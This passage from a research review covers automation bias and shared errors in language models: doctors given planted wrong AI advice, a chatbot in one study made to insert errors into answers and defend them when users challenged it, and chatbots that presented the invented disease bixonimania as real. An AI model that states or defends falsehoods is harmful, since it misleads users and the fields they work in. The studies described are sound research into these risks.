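Correlations between pairs of models can understate the risk that a large group will all fail on the same problem. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave mathematics problems to 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 failed on the same 5.2% of the problems, over twice the 2.3% that Chen had predicted from how often pairs failed together. The models may have given different wrong answers, and the 5.2% figure is based on only 17 problems.

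Using models from different companies seems an obvious remedy, but it may do little. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models accept the same false claim. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are their error rates on false claims and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors, the rate is

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Two models that are each wrong 20% of the time will both be wrong 4% of the time if their errors are independent, and 20% of the time if their errors are identical. Gorbett and colleagues compared 15 models, using simple classifiers to label claims true or false from each model's internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims labeled true for both models fell only from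 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. Differences in accuracy between the pairs mattered more than family, so a reader looking for a second opinion would do better to choose an accurate model than one from a different family.

Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They asked models about opposite claims separately, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. Two models that accept both claims must share an error. The method misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, since these look like correct answers.

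Summaries written for each reader will often come from the same model. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) comes closest to testing that situation. Graduate students wrote their own prompts and put each science question to GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, 50 times. When at least 80% of a student's 50 answers agreed, the majority answer was still wrong 48% of the time. On 28% of the questions, every student who tried the question got a confidently wrong result, so rewording the request often failed to remove the error. Part of the agreement came from the model's bias toward answer options in certain positions, which would not affect a written summary.

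These experiments mostly used questions with a few fixed answers, and free writing leaves more room for mistakes to differ. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) examined code that models wrote in the programming language Rust. Of the modules the models invented, 55% came from more than one model, compared with only 25% of their other inventions. Summaries probably contain both shared and unshared errors. A wrong date may appear in only one reader's summary, but a tendency to broaden claims, which Peters and Chin-Yee found in most of the models they tested, would push all the summaries in the same direction.

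### Studies of personalised summaries

In *ReLay* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026), 50 people without medical training each read three expert-written summaries of medical reviews, then questioned a chatbot about three other reviews and received a personalised summary of each. They scored higher on comprehension with the personalised summaries (9.83 against 9.03 on average), though practice or the chat itself may have helped. They also rated these summaries as more faithful to the research, but their quality ratings were unrelated to how much they had understood.

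Chan and colleagues checked faithfulness separately, on summaries by five models. All five were less faithful to the source when they tailored the text to a reader. For GPT-5.2, the share of claims that the source supported fell from 97.6% to 95.2% when the model received a reader's survey answers, and to 92.3% when it received them as a first-person story. The drop was larger for explanations that the model added. A search of the medical literature supported 64% of them in the ordinary summaries, but only about half in the tailored ones. The search retrieved just five passages, so some of the unsupported explanations may have been true.

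In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026) built a tool that infers a researcher's interests from a few papers and writes literature reports tailored to those interests. The 21 computer scientists who tried it were satisfied with 73% of what it produced. Their complaints revealed nine common faults that the automatic tests had missed, including profiles that applied something true of a few papers to all of a person's work. Balepur and colleagues also saw signs that users trusted the tool too much. It highlighted the passages that answered each of a user's requests, and when it highlighted nothing, some users concluded that there was nothing to find, even though the tool might have failed.

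*Information Satisfaction* (2026) had 20 volunteers choose between summaries to see whether they preferred those written for their own background. The researchers expected people with different backgrounds to disagree about the same summary, so they did not treat disagreement as a sign of poor quality. *Facets, Taxonomies, and Syntheses* (2025) compared how 23 researchers worked with an ordinary chatbot and with a tool that organises a literature into generated categories and overviews.

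None of these four studies measured how errors spread. Their participants judged texts on their own and did not have to agree with people who had read other versions. To find out whether personalised summaries protect a community, researchers would have to give some groups one shared summary and others a different summary for each member, let the members talk, and count how many still believed a known error at the end.

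## Doctors given wrong advice by a language model

A false statement in a summary misleads a field only if somebody accepts it. Medicine is a good place to test whether people do, because doctors know their subject and researchers can choose cases with a known answer. In several trials, researchers have planted errors in AI advice given to doctors and counted how often the doctors accepted them. The method comes from research on aircraft cockpits.

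### The flight simulator

In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) compared people's errors in a simulated flight with and without a computer that monitored the instruments. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes what is evidently the same experiment in more detail. Each of the 80 participants, all students, used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a map and a set of gauges, and had to press the correct button whenever the aircraft passed a marker or a gauge entered its red zone. Half had only these instruments. The other half also had a computer aid that displayed a message about each event and the action to take. The researchers told this group that the aid could miss events or give wrong instructions, but that the instruments were always right.

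Out of 100 events, the aid failed to flag six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. These faults gave the students opportunities for both forms of automation bias:

- An *error of commission* is following a wrong prompt. On average the students obeyed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65%), although the instruments in front of them showed something else. Nearly a quarter obeyed all six.
- An *error of omission* is missing something because the machine did not flag it. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of the six unflagged events (41%). Students without it missed only 0.18 (3%) of the same events, so the aid had made people less watchful.

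Doctors who rely on a summary can make errors of commission, such as copying a wrong dose from it, and errors of omission, such as overlooking a side effect that it left out.

The students underrated the aid, guessing that it flagged about 81% of events when it flagged 94%. Those who felt it took over responsibility for the task made more errors of both kinds. In an interview for Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), Skitka compared this to the way people slack off in a group, with the computer as a member of the team. Skitka also suggested that people like shortcuts and tend to treat a computer as an authority.

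Professional pilots made the same kind of mistake in another simulation that Aviation Today describes. Nearly all of them shut down an engine when a warning system falsely reported a fire, although the researchers had reminded them beforehand of five other signs of an engine fire that they could check. Yet on a questionnaire afterwards, they answered that the warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

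In the 1999 study, students with the aid responded correctly to an average of 88.7 of the 100 events, and students without it to 83.7. The paper's abstract reports that the students without the aid did better, which is true of the events on which the aid failed. An aid can cause errors that people would not have made alone and still make them more accurate overall, so the medical trials are harder to interpret than they seem from their headlines.

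### Three altered cases out of six

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) tested whether the same thing happens with a chatbot. The participants were 44 registered doctors from several medical institutions in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered what language models can do, how to write prompts, and how to evaluate the output critically.

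Between June and August 2025, each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six patients from written descriptions. The doctors could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as their usual reference sources. The researchers randomly assigned 22 doctors to receive the model's recommendations unaltered and 22 to receive recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The trial's registration, reproduced in ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes these as subtle errors that a trained doctor should still be able to identify.

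Three doctors then marked the answers without knowing which group each came from. The main score covered the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the doctor's proposed next steps. A second score covered only the doctor's first choice of diagnosis. According to the registry MedPath, the best answer earned 18 points, a clinically reasonable alternative earned 9, and a wrong answer earned 0.

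| Score | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| First-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages cover all six cases, including the three in which both groups saw the same advice. If the groups did equally well on those three, the doctors given wrong advice scored about 28 points lower on the altered cases. Some of them may never have read the errors, because NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT. The loss was presumably larger among those who did.

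The trial had no untrained doctors for comparison, so its result doesn't show that the course was useless. Skitka tested training directly in a second simulator experiment with 144 students. Those who learned about the two kinds of error beforehand obeyed an average of 2.59 of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training. Telling students that they must verify the aid's instructions made no significant difference, and neither kind of training reduced omissions. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial of an additional prompt to scrutinise the advice, given to doctors who have already taken an AI course.

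A more serious problem with the design is that every doctor had access to AI. The trial compared good advice with partly bad advice, so the 14-point difference combines the loss of useful help with any harm from bad advice. Suppose a doctor would score 70% alone and 85% with good advice. If bad advice brings the score back to 70%, the doctor has lost the model's help but is no worse off than without it. If the score falls to 55%, the bad advice has led the doctor to give wrong answers to questions they would have got right alone. The trial could have distinguished these effects only by including a third group that worked without AI.

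Other research suggests that the second effect is real. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 healthcare professionals that did have a baseline. The review reports that wrong AI advice reduced accuracy significantly below that baseline, while correct advice made an accurate decision ten times as likely. The tenfold figure probably refers to odds, since accuracy that is already above 10% cannot increase tenfold.

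### A disease that does not exist

In the Pakistani trial, a doctor could have reached a wrong diagnosis without any help from ChatGPT. Bastien Le Guellec and colleagues, some of them at Lille University Hospital in France, ruled this out in *Hallucination by proxy in LLM-assisted differential diagnosis* (2026) by using a made-up disease, "neurocadmiumatosis". They altered the hidden instructions of a diagnostic assistant based on a language model so that it would suggest this disease as the most likely diagnosis. Then 41 doctors, some at the institution and some online, used the assistant to make diagnoses from brain scans.

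*AIが生成した“存在しない病名”、研修医の44％が信用* (山下, 2026), a Japanese news report on the study, says that 18 of the doctors (44%) included neurocadmiumatosis in their list of possible diagnoses. Fifteen of these 18 still put the correct diagnosis first and the invented disease second or third. The 18 doctors' median confidence was 37% in the invented disease and 80% in the diagnosis they ranked first.

The news report's headline states that 44% of trainee doctors believed in the disease. The figure in the article is a share of all 41 doctors, and most of the 18 doctors behind that figure considered the disease possible but thought something else more likely. The headline therefore makes a broader and more confident claim than the study supports, as many AI summaries do. Still, 37% is high confidence in a disease that a quick search would have failed to find.

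Of the 26 doctors with no more than six months of training in neuroradiology, 18 (69%) accepted the invented disease, while none of the 15 with more training did. If training were unrelated to acceptance, the chance that all 18 would come from the less trained group would be below one in 100,000. But the sample is too small to show that specialists are immune. If 18% of specialists would accept the disease, about 5% of samples of 15 would still include none who did. The researchers also did not assign the training, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, such as age or how often they used AI.

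The assistant was also useful. Participants' overall accuracy rose from 52% before they used it to 61% afterwards, with similar gains among doctors who accepted neurocadmiumatosis and those who rejected it. A hospital that looked only at accuracy would have concluded that the assistant worked well and missed that nearly half of its users were now considering an imaginary disease.

### How far experience protects

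*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an earlier study by Dratsch and colleagues in which experience gave less protection. The researchers had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and grade each on the standard scale for breast images. With each mammogram, the radiologists saw a suggested grade that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had chosen it. They made the first ten suggestions correct to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 wrong.

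The last two columns of the table below, calculated from these results, show how often the radiologists would be right overall if 30% of the suggestions were wrong, as in the experiment, or if only 5% were.

| Readers | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when it was wrong | Right overall if 30% are wrong | Right overall if 5% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% | 77% |
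| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% | 78% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% | 80% |

Experience made hardly any difference when the suggestions were right, but when they were wrong, the very experienced readers did more than twice as well as the beginners. Even so, they gave the wrong grade more than half the time. The neuroradiologists' perfect record in Lille may therefore be partly due to the kind of error. A specialist who knows all the likely diseases in the field can notice an unfamiliar one. A wrong mammogram grade is still a real grade, so the reader has to judge the image afresh to see that it does not fit.

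When a research summary states a claim more broadly than the paper did, the error is more like the wrong grade. The drug and the disease it names are real, so even an expert sees nothing unfamiliar.

The people who gain most from AI may also be the worst at rejecting its mistakes. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI diagnostic aid helps novice MRI readers but experts not so much* describes a study in which 12 doctors each wrote descriptions of 40 brain scans and then diagnosed them. Four were neuroradiologists, four were training in radiology, and four were training in neurology or neurosurgery. A language model was less accurate when it worked from the less experienced doctors' descriptions, but its help improved those doctors' accuracy more. They therefore have good reason to use it, even though they are poorly placed to notice when it is wrong.

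### What planted errors measure

Planting errors in a model's advice lets researchers measure how people respond to wrong advice. It doesn't show how often the model gives wrong advice, because the researchers set that rate. In the Pakistani trial, Qazi and colleagues made the advice wrong in half the cases, so ChatGPT-4o's own error rate did not affect the result. The age of the model therefore matters less here than in the studies of summaries. A newer model would make fewer mistakes of its own, but doctors might accept planted ones just as readily.

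To estimate the net effect of using AI, one needs to know how often the advice is wrong, which can be called *e*:

accuracy with AI = (1 − *e*) × accuracy with right advice + *e* × accuracy with wrong advice

This formula, which produced the last two columns of the mammogram table, also gives the error rate at which the AI stops helping. Suppose, for illustration, that the inexperienced radiologists would have graded 70% of the images correctly by themselves. Right suggestions would then raise their accuracy by 9.7 percentage points, and wrong ones would lower it by 50.2. The AI would help them overall if fewer than about 16% of its suggestions were wrong. The experiment's 30% error rate would therefore make them less accurate, while a rate of 5% would clearly help them.

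People's response to a wrong suggestion probably depends on how rare such suggestions are, and the formula does not account for this. In the flight simulator, students who thought the aid often gave wrong instructions obeyed fewer of them. As models improve, their users will have less reason to be suspicious and may accept a larger share of the remaining errors. The total number of accepted errors could still fall, but by less than the improvement in the models would suggest.

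Other trials have measured the net effect by giving some doctors access to a language model and comparing them with doctors who have none. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* summarises several. In one, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well by itself, which suggests that people also reject good advice. A later trial found a modest improvement in how doctors managed patients' care. The benefits may be larger when doctors have been trained in AI or work through the case with the model. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026), a study of 185 second-year medical students, AI use was also associated with higher accuracy.

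These results are compatible with the trials with planted errors, because a tool can raise the average quality of diagnoses while making the remaining mistakes harder to notice. The average may matter most to the patients of one hospital, but unnoticed mistakes matter more in a research field because other people will build on them.

### From one doctor's mistake to a field's

A wrong diagnosis can seriously harm a patient, but it normally concerns only that patient, and other doctors don't learn medicine from it. Even if all 18 doctors in the French study had ended up believing that neurocadmiumatosis was real, what their field held to be true would not have changed.

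Before the belief can spread, the same error has to reach many people. The researchers ensured this in the trials by planting the error. Outside a trial, many people would have to read the same summary or use models that make the same error.

Somebody also has to write the error down where others will look for knowledge, and the doctors' doubts could easily disappear at this point. One of the doctors who ranked neurocadmiumatosis third, with a confidence of 37%, might later publish a report on the patient with a sentence advising colleagues to consider the disease when they see a similar scan. That sentence would match what the doctor did, but it would leave out the 37% and the fact that the idea came from a chatbot. A reader would reasonably assume that the disease exists and that the doctor had a medical reason to think of it.

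Finally, an error like this spreads only if the people who could correct it miss it or keep quiet. A single specialist could have stopped this one. Even without a specialist, a group would rarely be unanimous. If each doctor with little training has a 69% chance of accepting the disease as real and they judge separately, all five members of a team will accept it only 16% of the time, and all ten members of a larger team 2% of the time. But a doctor who leaves neurocadmiumatosis off a list does not tell anyone that the disease is not real. The others may never learn of the doctor's doubts, or may assume the doctor preferred a different diagnosis.

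Adding a second person doesn't necessarily reduce errors, even when checking is part of that person's job. In Skitka's second experiment, 48 students worked alone and 96 worked in pairs. Both members of each pair were responsible for watching the instruments, but the co-pilot also had multiplication problems to do. The pairs did not make significantly fewer errors of either kind than the students who worked alone. Peer reviewers are in a similar position to the co-pilot, because they share responsibility for a paper with its authors and have other work to do.

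The students could check the aid by glancing at a gauge, but checking a summary of 40 papers could take days. People tend to defer to an AI more when its output is harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. In a clinic, patients keep supplying new evidence, a safeguard that a research literature lacks. A doctor may see that a patient treated for the wrong disease does not get better, but a scientist who wrongly mentions the same disease in a paper's introduction can go an entire career without such a warning.

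## When readers follow AI too much and when too little

Planting errors in an AI's advice works well for measuring how often people accept wrong advice, but poorly for measuring how often they ignore good advice. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025; revised August 2026) used a task on which people could make either mistake.

### Fact-checking with an AI's estimate

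In July 2024, 1,501 people from the online panel Prolific, roughly representative of US adults, each judged whether 30 statements based on Wikipedia were true. With each statement they saw GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that it was true and a link to a Google search on the subject. They gave their own probability, and anything above 50% counted as "true". They earned 35 cents for each correct answer and a chance to win $20, and they saw the right answer after each answer they gave.

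The researchers had adjusted the estimates so that they were *calibrated*: of the statements rated 80% likely to be true, about 80% were true. They explained this to the participants. A participant who knew nothing about a statement could therefore answer "true" whenever the estimate was above 50% and be right as often as the estimate implied.

In September 2024 about 2,000 other people judged 40 statements each, eight under each of five arrangements. The table adds the score that GPT-4o's estimates would have achieved with no human involved:

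| Who decided | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| People without the AI's estimate | 68.9% |
| People with the estimate | 72.3% |
| People with a rougher estimate that had only three levels | 72.5% |
| The AI alone | 73.3% |
| The AI when it was confident, otherwise people without the estimate | 74.7% |
| The AI when it was confident, otherwise people with the estimate | 74.9% |

The estimate helped people, but they often relied on it too little. When GPT-4o's estimate was 50%, participants in the first stage were right 62% of the time, so their own judgment added something. But when the estimate was below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better on average to follow it. In the second stage, people who saw an estimate of 81% judged 78% of the statements correctly. They would have been right about 81% if they had answered "true" every time, so underreliance clearly lost them a little accuracy.

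The same people also made less effort when the AI was confident. In the first stage, they spent about 40% less time on a statement when the estimate was 100% than when it was 50%. In the second stage, seeing the estimates reduced their use of outside sources from 69% to 63% of statements, and their average time per statement from 48 to 45 seconds. They still gave the AI too little weight when they answered. The reduced effort did little harm overall, though it made people's own evidence somewhat less accurate on statements that GPT-4o rated as probably false.

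People might underuse an estimate because they distrust the AI or because they think too highly of what they know themselves. Of the statements that participants in the first stage rated as certainly false, 29% were true. To separate the two causes, Agarwal and colleagues estimated how much weight people gave to each source. Suppose that true and false statements are equally common, that the AI puts a statement at 80%, and that the reader's own search, properly weighed, would justify only 30%. The odds are 4 to 1 from the AI and 3 to 7 from the search. If the two are independent, the reader should multiply them:

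4 × 3/7 ≈ 1.7, or a probability of 63%

The participants behaved roughly as if they raised the AI's odds to the power of 0.8 and their own to the power of 1.6:

4^0.8 × (3/7)^1.6 ≈ 0.78, or a probability of 44%

They would therefore answer "false" when the evidence favours "true", mainly because they were too confident in their own doubts. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting the neglect of the AI would raise it by 0.1 points. They had not planned this analysis in advance, and it assumes that everyone combines evidence in the same way.

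An earlier study by Agarwal and others found the opposite cause in radiologists, who discounted the AI. Their powers were 0.26 for the AI and 0.87 for themselves. In the example above, a radiologist would end up at 41%, close to the layperson's answer. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, whereas amateurs overrate themselves and are more open to advice.

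Underreliance loses more accuracy when the model is better. With GPT-4o, people who saw the model's estimates did slightly better than the model itself on a sample of the statements (74.1% against 73.3%). GPT-5.6 Sol with web search classified 86.4% of the same sample correctly, and more than half of the apparent errors that the researchers checked by hand came from wrong or ambiguous labels in the database. If people responded to its estimates as they had to GPT-4o's, they would score only 83.0%.

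The experiment also shows a problem with the usual measure of overreliance, how often people accept the AI's errors. Without other evidence, a person does best by always following estimates of 90%, but will then accept all the AI's errors. In a trial with planted errors, this person would look very overreliant. Someone who rejected half of all advice at random would accept fewer errors but be wrong far more often.

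### What people do on screen

In the fact-checking experiment, the AI supplied a single number. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, recorded how people work with longer text. They gave 77 participants from two universities three tasks to do with a GPT-4 chatbot, and had it insert errors and defend them when challenged. The participants had 15 minutes for each task, or for each round of the quiz:

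- In a survival quiz, they ranked 15 items by their usefulness on the moon or in a desert, once with the chatbot and once without. The overreliance score was based on how much further their ranking was from the experts' when they used the chatbot.
- They summarised a 700-word scientific article. The chatbot had 11 errors to insert, such as the claim that sneezing flushes out cells, where the article had "particulates". The score was the share of these errors that survived in the participant's summary.
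- They planned a trip to Copenhagen, with 20 possible errors such as wrong admission prices. The researchers scored the plans in the same way as the summaries.

The researchers logged every click, scroll, keystroke and paste, divided the logs into overlapping windows of 10 to 60 seconds, and used software to group similar sequences. Five patterns were associated with overreliance:

| Task | People with high overreliance | People with low overreliance |
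|---|---|---|
| Trip | Pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, without editing | Pasted one to three times a minute and revised some of the text |
| Article and trip | No matching pattern | Began by reading the task page closely |
| Quiz | Returned to the chatbot for each item they ranked | Read its answer once, then ranked the items themselves |
| Article | Scrolled quickly and pasted long passages | Went to particular places and edited words and phrases |
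| Quiz | Paused, questioned the chatbot's answer, then accepted it | No matching pattern |

The last pattern, seen in nine people, is the most surprising because they had noticed that something might be wrong. They asked the chatbot about it and did not look elsewhere. One "discussed with it the reasons for my disagreement, and it convinced me". A reader who asks a chatbot whether its own summary is correct runs the same risk.

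These are correlations, so they don't show that reading the task first helps people avoid errors. More careful people may both read the task first and avoid more errors. The researchers had also told participants to use the chatbot and set time limits that made its help necessary, which must have encouraged copying. In the scores for the article and the trip, an error counted as avoided even if the participant just left out that detail.

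### When automation bias appears

*Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviewed 35 experiments from the previous ten years, with 19,774 participants in total. About a third of the experiments were in healthcare.

Workload and time pressure generally make the bias worse. In one experiment, people stayed closer to an AI's suggestion when they had less time to decide after seeing it, and trusted their own judgement more when they had longer to study the problem beforehand. In a study of hiring decisions, participants who examined the AI's recommendations more thoroughly chose better candidates. Warning participants that the AI could be wrong made them check more, but stressing their responsibility for the decision had no significant effect.

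Expertise in the subject is the most consistent protection, though a weak one, as the mammogram experiment showed. In a study of 30 doctors reading heart tracings, a wrong automatic diagnosis cut accuracy from 85% to 42% among those training in cardiology, and from 86% to 27% among the others. Knowing more about AI does not always help. When 9,000 people classified aircraft in an experiment, those who knew very little about AI tended to distrust it, those with moderate knowledge relied on it too much, and those who knew most came closest to the right balance. A short course on AI could therefore move some people from distrusting it to relying on it too much.

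Explanations of the AI's reasoning often fail to help. When 92 radiologists saw heatmaps of the image areas that led to an AI's suggestion, their accuracy improved only if the suggestion was right. If it was wrong, the heatmaps tended to make them find disease that was not there. But a maze-solving experiment with 731 people suggests that explanations can reduce overreliance when the task is hard and the explanation is easy to use, presumably because checking the AI's answer then takes less effort than doing the task from scratch.

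Three of the studies found no automation bias. In one, on teachers' contracts, participants were more willing to dismiss teachers with Moroccan-sounding names than teachers with Dutch names and similarly low scores. In the other two, police officers and mental health professionals also favoured advice that matched what they already thought. Romeo and Conti reply that people sometimes follow wrong advice even when they express reluctance. In another study, radiologists rated advice as worse when they thought it came from an AI, but relied on it anyway.

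The review probably overstates how common the bias is, because its search terms favoured studies that tested for it. Most of the tasks also had a few fixed answers, which makes them more like making a diagnosis than reading a page of text.

### How one reader can make both mistakes

*Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins et al., 2025) describes the decision to rely on AI as depending on how likely people think the AI is to be right, how likely they think they are to be right themselves, and what is at stake. Differences in people's confidence in their own judgment may explain much of the apparent conflict. People in the fact-checking experiment could look up a statement in under a minute, and whatever they found made them overconfident. Someone who has no opinion and can't easily form one has nothing to compare with the AI's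 answer.

Experiments on when people see AI advice support this. In one that Romeo and Conti describe, people assessed whether a defendant was guilty. Those who saw the AI's assessment before forming their own were significantly more likely to agree with it when it was wrong. In another, some radiologists and cardiologists who judged first kept their own view when the AI disagreed, while others came to trust the AI too much after it agreed with them.

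The same scientist could therefore trust AI too little on one question and too much on another. A heart specialist who asks a chatbot about a familiar drug already has a view and knows which trial to check, and may dismiss a correct answer that conflicts with that view. If the same specialist then asks about gut bacteria in mice, they have no view and would need hours to form one, so they probably won't challenge a wrong answer. This is an inference from separate experiments, none of which varied both prior opinion and the effort of checking for the same people.

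The account also has exceptions. The doctors reading heart tracings could form their own opinion, but many still followed the wrong diagnosis. In Skitka's flight simulator, students could check an instruction by glancing at a gauge, but they obeyed most of the wrong ones. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* distinguishes a weak form of automation bias, in which people follow a system without consulting easily available contrary evidence, from a strong form, in which they follow it even when they know about such evidence. Making evidence easy to check can reduce the weak form only if people then look at it, and the students in the simulator were busy tracking a target.

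Following AI too much may later lead a reader to follow it too little. If a reader accepts a false claim from a summary and months later remembers it as something they know, they may give it the extra weight that Agarwal's participants gave to their own findings, and reject a better summary that contradicts it. None of these studies tested whether people treat remembered AI text this way.

### Reading about an unfamiliar field

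Someone reading an AI summary of an unfamiliar literature is in conditions that favour overreliance. The reader has no opinion yet, checking is slow, a mistake may never come to light, and the summary comes without a calibrated probability that it is correct. The claim that readers rely too much on such summaries is an inference, but experiments on AI search and reading have tested parts of it.

Readers accept errors from AI search. In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023), people who used AI search to compare products decided faster than those who used an ordinary search engine. They were about as accurate when the AI was right, but they also relied on it when it was wrong. In *Can You Tell Me?* (2026), people answered yes-or-no health questions less accurately when the AI-generated overview above the search results was wrong.

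Many people who search never open the sources. *The Rise of AI Search* (2026) cites a study in which people clicked an ordinary Google result in 8% of visits when an AI summary appeared, and in 15% when none did. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), based on a month of browsing by 900 Americans, also links AI summaries to fewer clicks. Google may show summaries more often for questions that need no further reading, so the summaries may not explain the whole difference. Links can still make a summary more persuasive to people who don't open them. An experiment described in *The Rise of AI Search* found that citations increased trust even when they were wrong or invented.

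People may also learn too little from a summary to notice a mistake in it. *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025) reports seven experiments with 10,462 participants, who tended to gain shallower knowledge from an AI's synthesis than from web links, even when the core facts were the same. *Chatbots may make learning feel easy*, in Science News Explores, reports that participants who had used AI wrote less informative advice for a friend about what they had learned. Summaries may reduce understanding most among good readers. *Human-AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (2025) describes a study by Etkin and colleagues in which people with strong comprehension skills understood AI summaries less accurately than the original texts, possibly because the summaries left out critical details.

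Ma, Yue and Li (2026), in *Responsible use of generative AI in Chinese vocational education*, tracked the eye movements of 96 students randomly assigned to use only AI, only web search, or both. They told all the students to verify their answers. The AI-only group finished fastest and trusted its tool most, but paid less attention to sources and tried less often to compare them. Of the students with both tools, 78% tried to cross-check, and this group did best on a similar follow-up task, for which it kept both tools. The AI-only group had no search engine to check against, which may account for part of the difference. Because all the students were told to verify, the experiment also does not show what students with both tools would do without that instruction.

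There is less evidence on scientists. In *AI Overviews in Academic Search* (2026), 30 people used a social science search engine with and without AI summaries. They rarely expanded the summaries, and the summaries made no significant difference to how confident they felt in their decisions. A summary does no harm if nobody reads it, but scientists who seek one out may behave differently.

*Making Sense of Animal-to-Human Drug Development Evidence* (2026) reports interviews with people who work on drug development, whose use of AI varied widely. One had largely replaced manual searching with AI tools. Another had stopped using AI to find literature after getting too many invented sources, and so also missed any correct results it would have found. Several checked AI output against the original papers, but found this difficult when the tool did not link each claim to a passage.

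None of these experiments gave scientists a wrong summary of an unfamiliar field and then tracked what they published. The closest evidence is a small survey in *GhostCite* (2026), in which 13 of 75 researchers who used AI admitted citing papers it suggested without reading them.

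## An invented disease that reached the medical literature

In 2024 a team led by Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, made up an eye condition called bixonimania and wrote about it online to see whether chatbots would repeat it. The supposed cause was blue light from screens, and the main symptom was pink eyelids. Chatbots repeated the claim, and before the end of the year a peer-reviewed paper on dark circles around the eyes had repeated it too.

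Osmanovic Thunström got the idea from teaching, she told Scientific American in *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*. Her students, mostly future doctors and psychologists, rarely knew where language models get their text, so she wanted an example she could trace from a passing mention on a web page to a chatbot's answer. Developers train their models largely on Common Crawl, an archive of web pages that a non-profit has collected since 2007. She expected a page from a university to carry more weight than most, so she invented a university and a researcher to work there. She also put the disease's name in a few blog posts, but did not promote it.

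| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 March 2024 | The first blog post about bixonimania appears on the website Medium |
| April 2024 | Three major chatbots describe the condition as real |
| 26 April 2024 | The first fake paper appears on Preprints.org, a site for papers that have not been through peer review |
| 6 May 2024 | The second fake paper appears on the same site |
| 27 November 2024 | The journal *Cureus* publishes a paper that cites the second fake paper |
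| 30 March 2026 | *Cureus* retracts that paper |
| 7 April 2026 | *Nature* publishes a report on the experiment |
| 10 April 2026 | Preprints.org withdraws both fake papers |

### What the chatbots answered

Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* repeats several examples from journalist Chris Stokel-Walker's *Nature* report. In April 2024 Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition". Google's Gemini attributed it to excessive exposure to blue light, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might be signs of it. Some of these answers followed questions that named bixonimania, and so implied that it exists, while others followed questions about blue light and discoloured eyelids.

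The chatbots probably found the fake pages by searching the web while they were answering. For most of April only the blog posts were online, and the first fake paper appeared in the last five days of the month, whereas companies usually finish collecting a model's training text months before they release it. Osmanovic Thunström describes the experiment mainly as a lesson about training data, though she also mentions that models now take in information from the internet in real time. Search can spread a claim to users within days, but the claim can also disappear from answers once someone takes the page down or publishes a better one. Claims learned in training take longer to reach users and are much harder to remove.

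When Osmanovic Thunström described only pink or red eyelids, the chatbots suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. They suggested bixonimania only after she had ruled these out, mentioned long hours in front of a screen and asked about blue-light glasses, and even then they suggested other kinds of discolouration first. A patient could easily have given the same information, but many conversations would have ended before that point. Her examples show that chatbots could repeat the claim, but not how often they did.

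Both magazines, writing in 2026, suggest that a user could still have received the diagnosis in 2025. After the *Nature* report, several chatbots began to give corrected answers. By then a search for the word would turn up articles about the hoax, so a chatbot could answer correctly without being able to recognise a fake. The improvement therefore gives little reason to think that the same chatbots would reject an invented disease that no journalist had exposed.

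### What a careful reader would have seen

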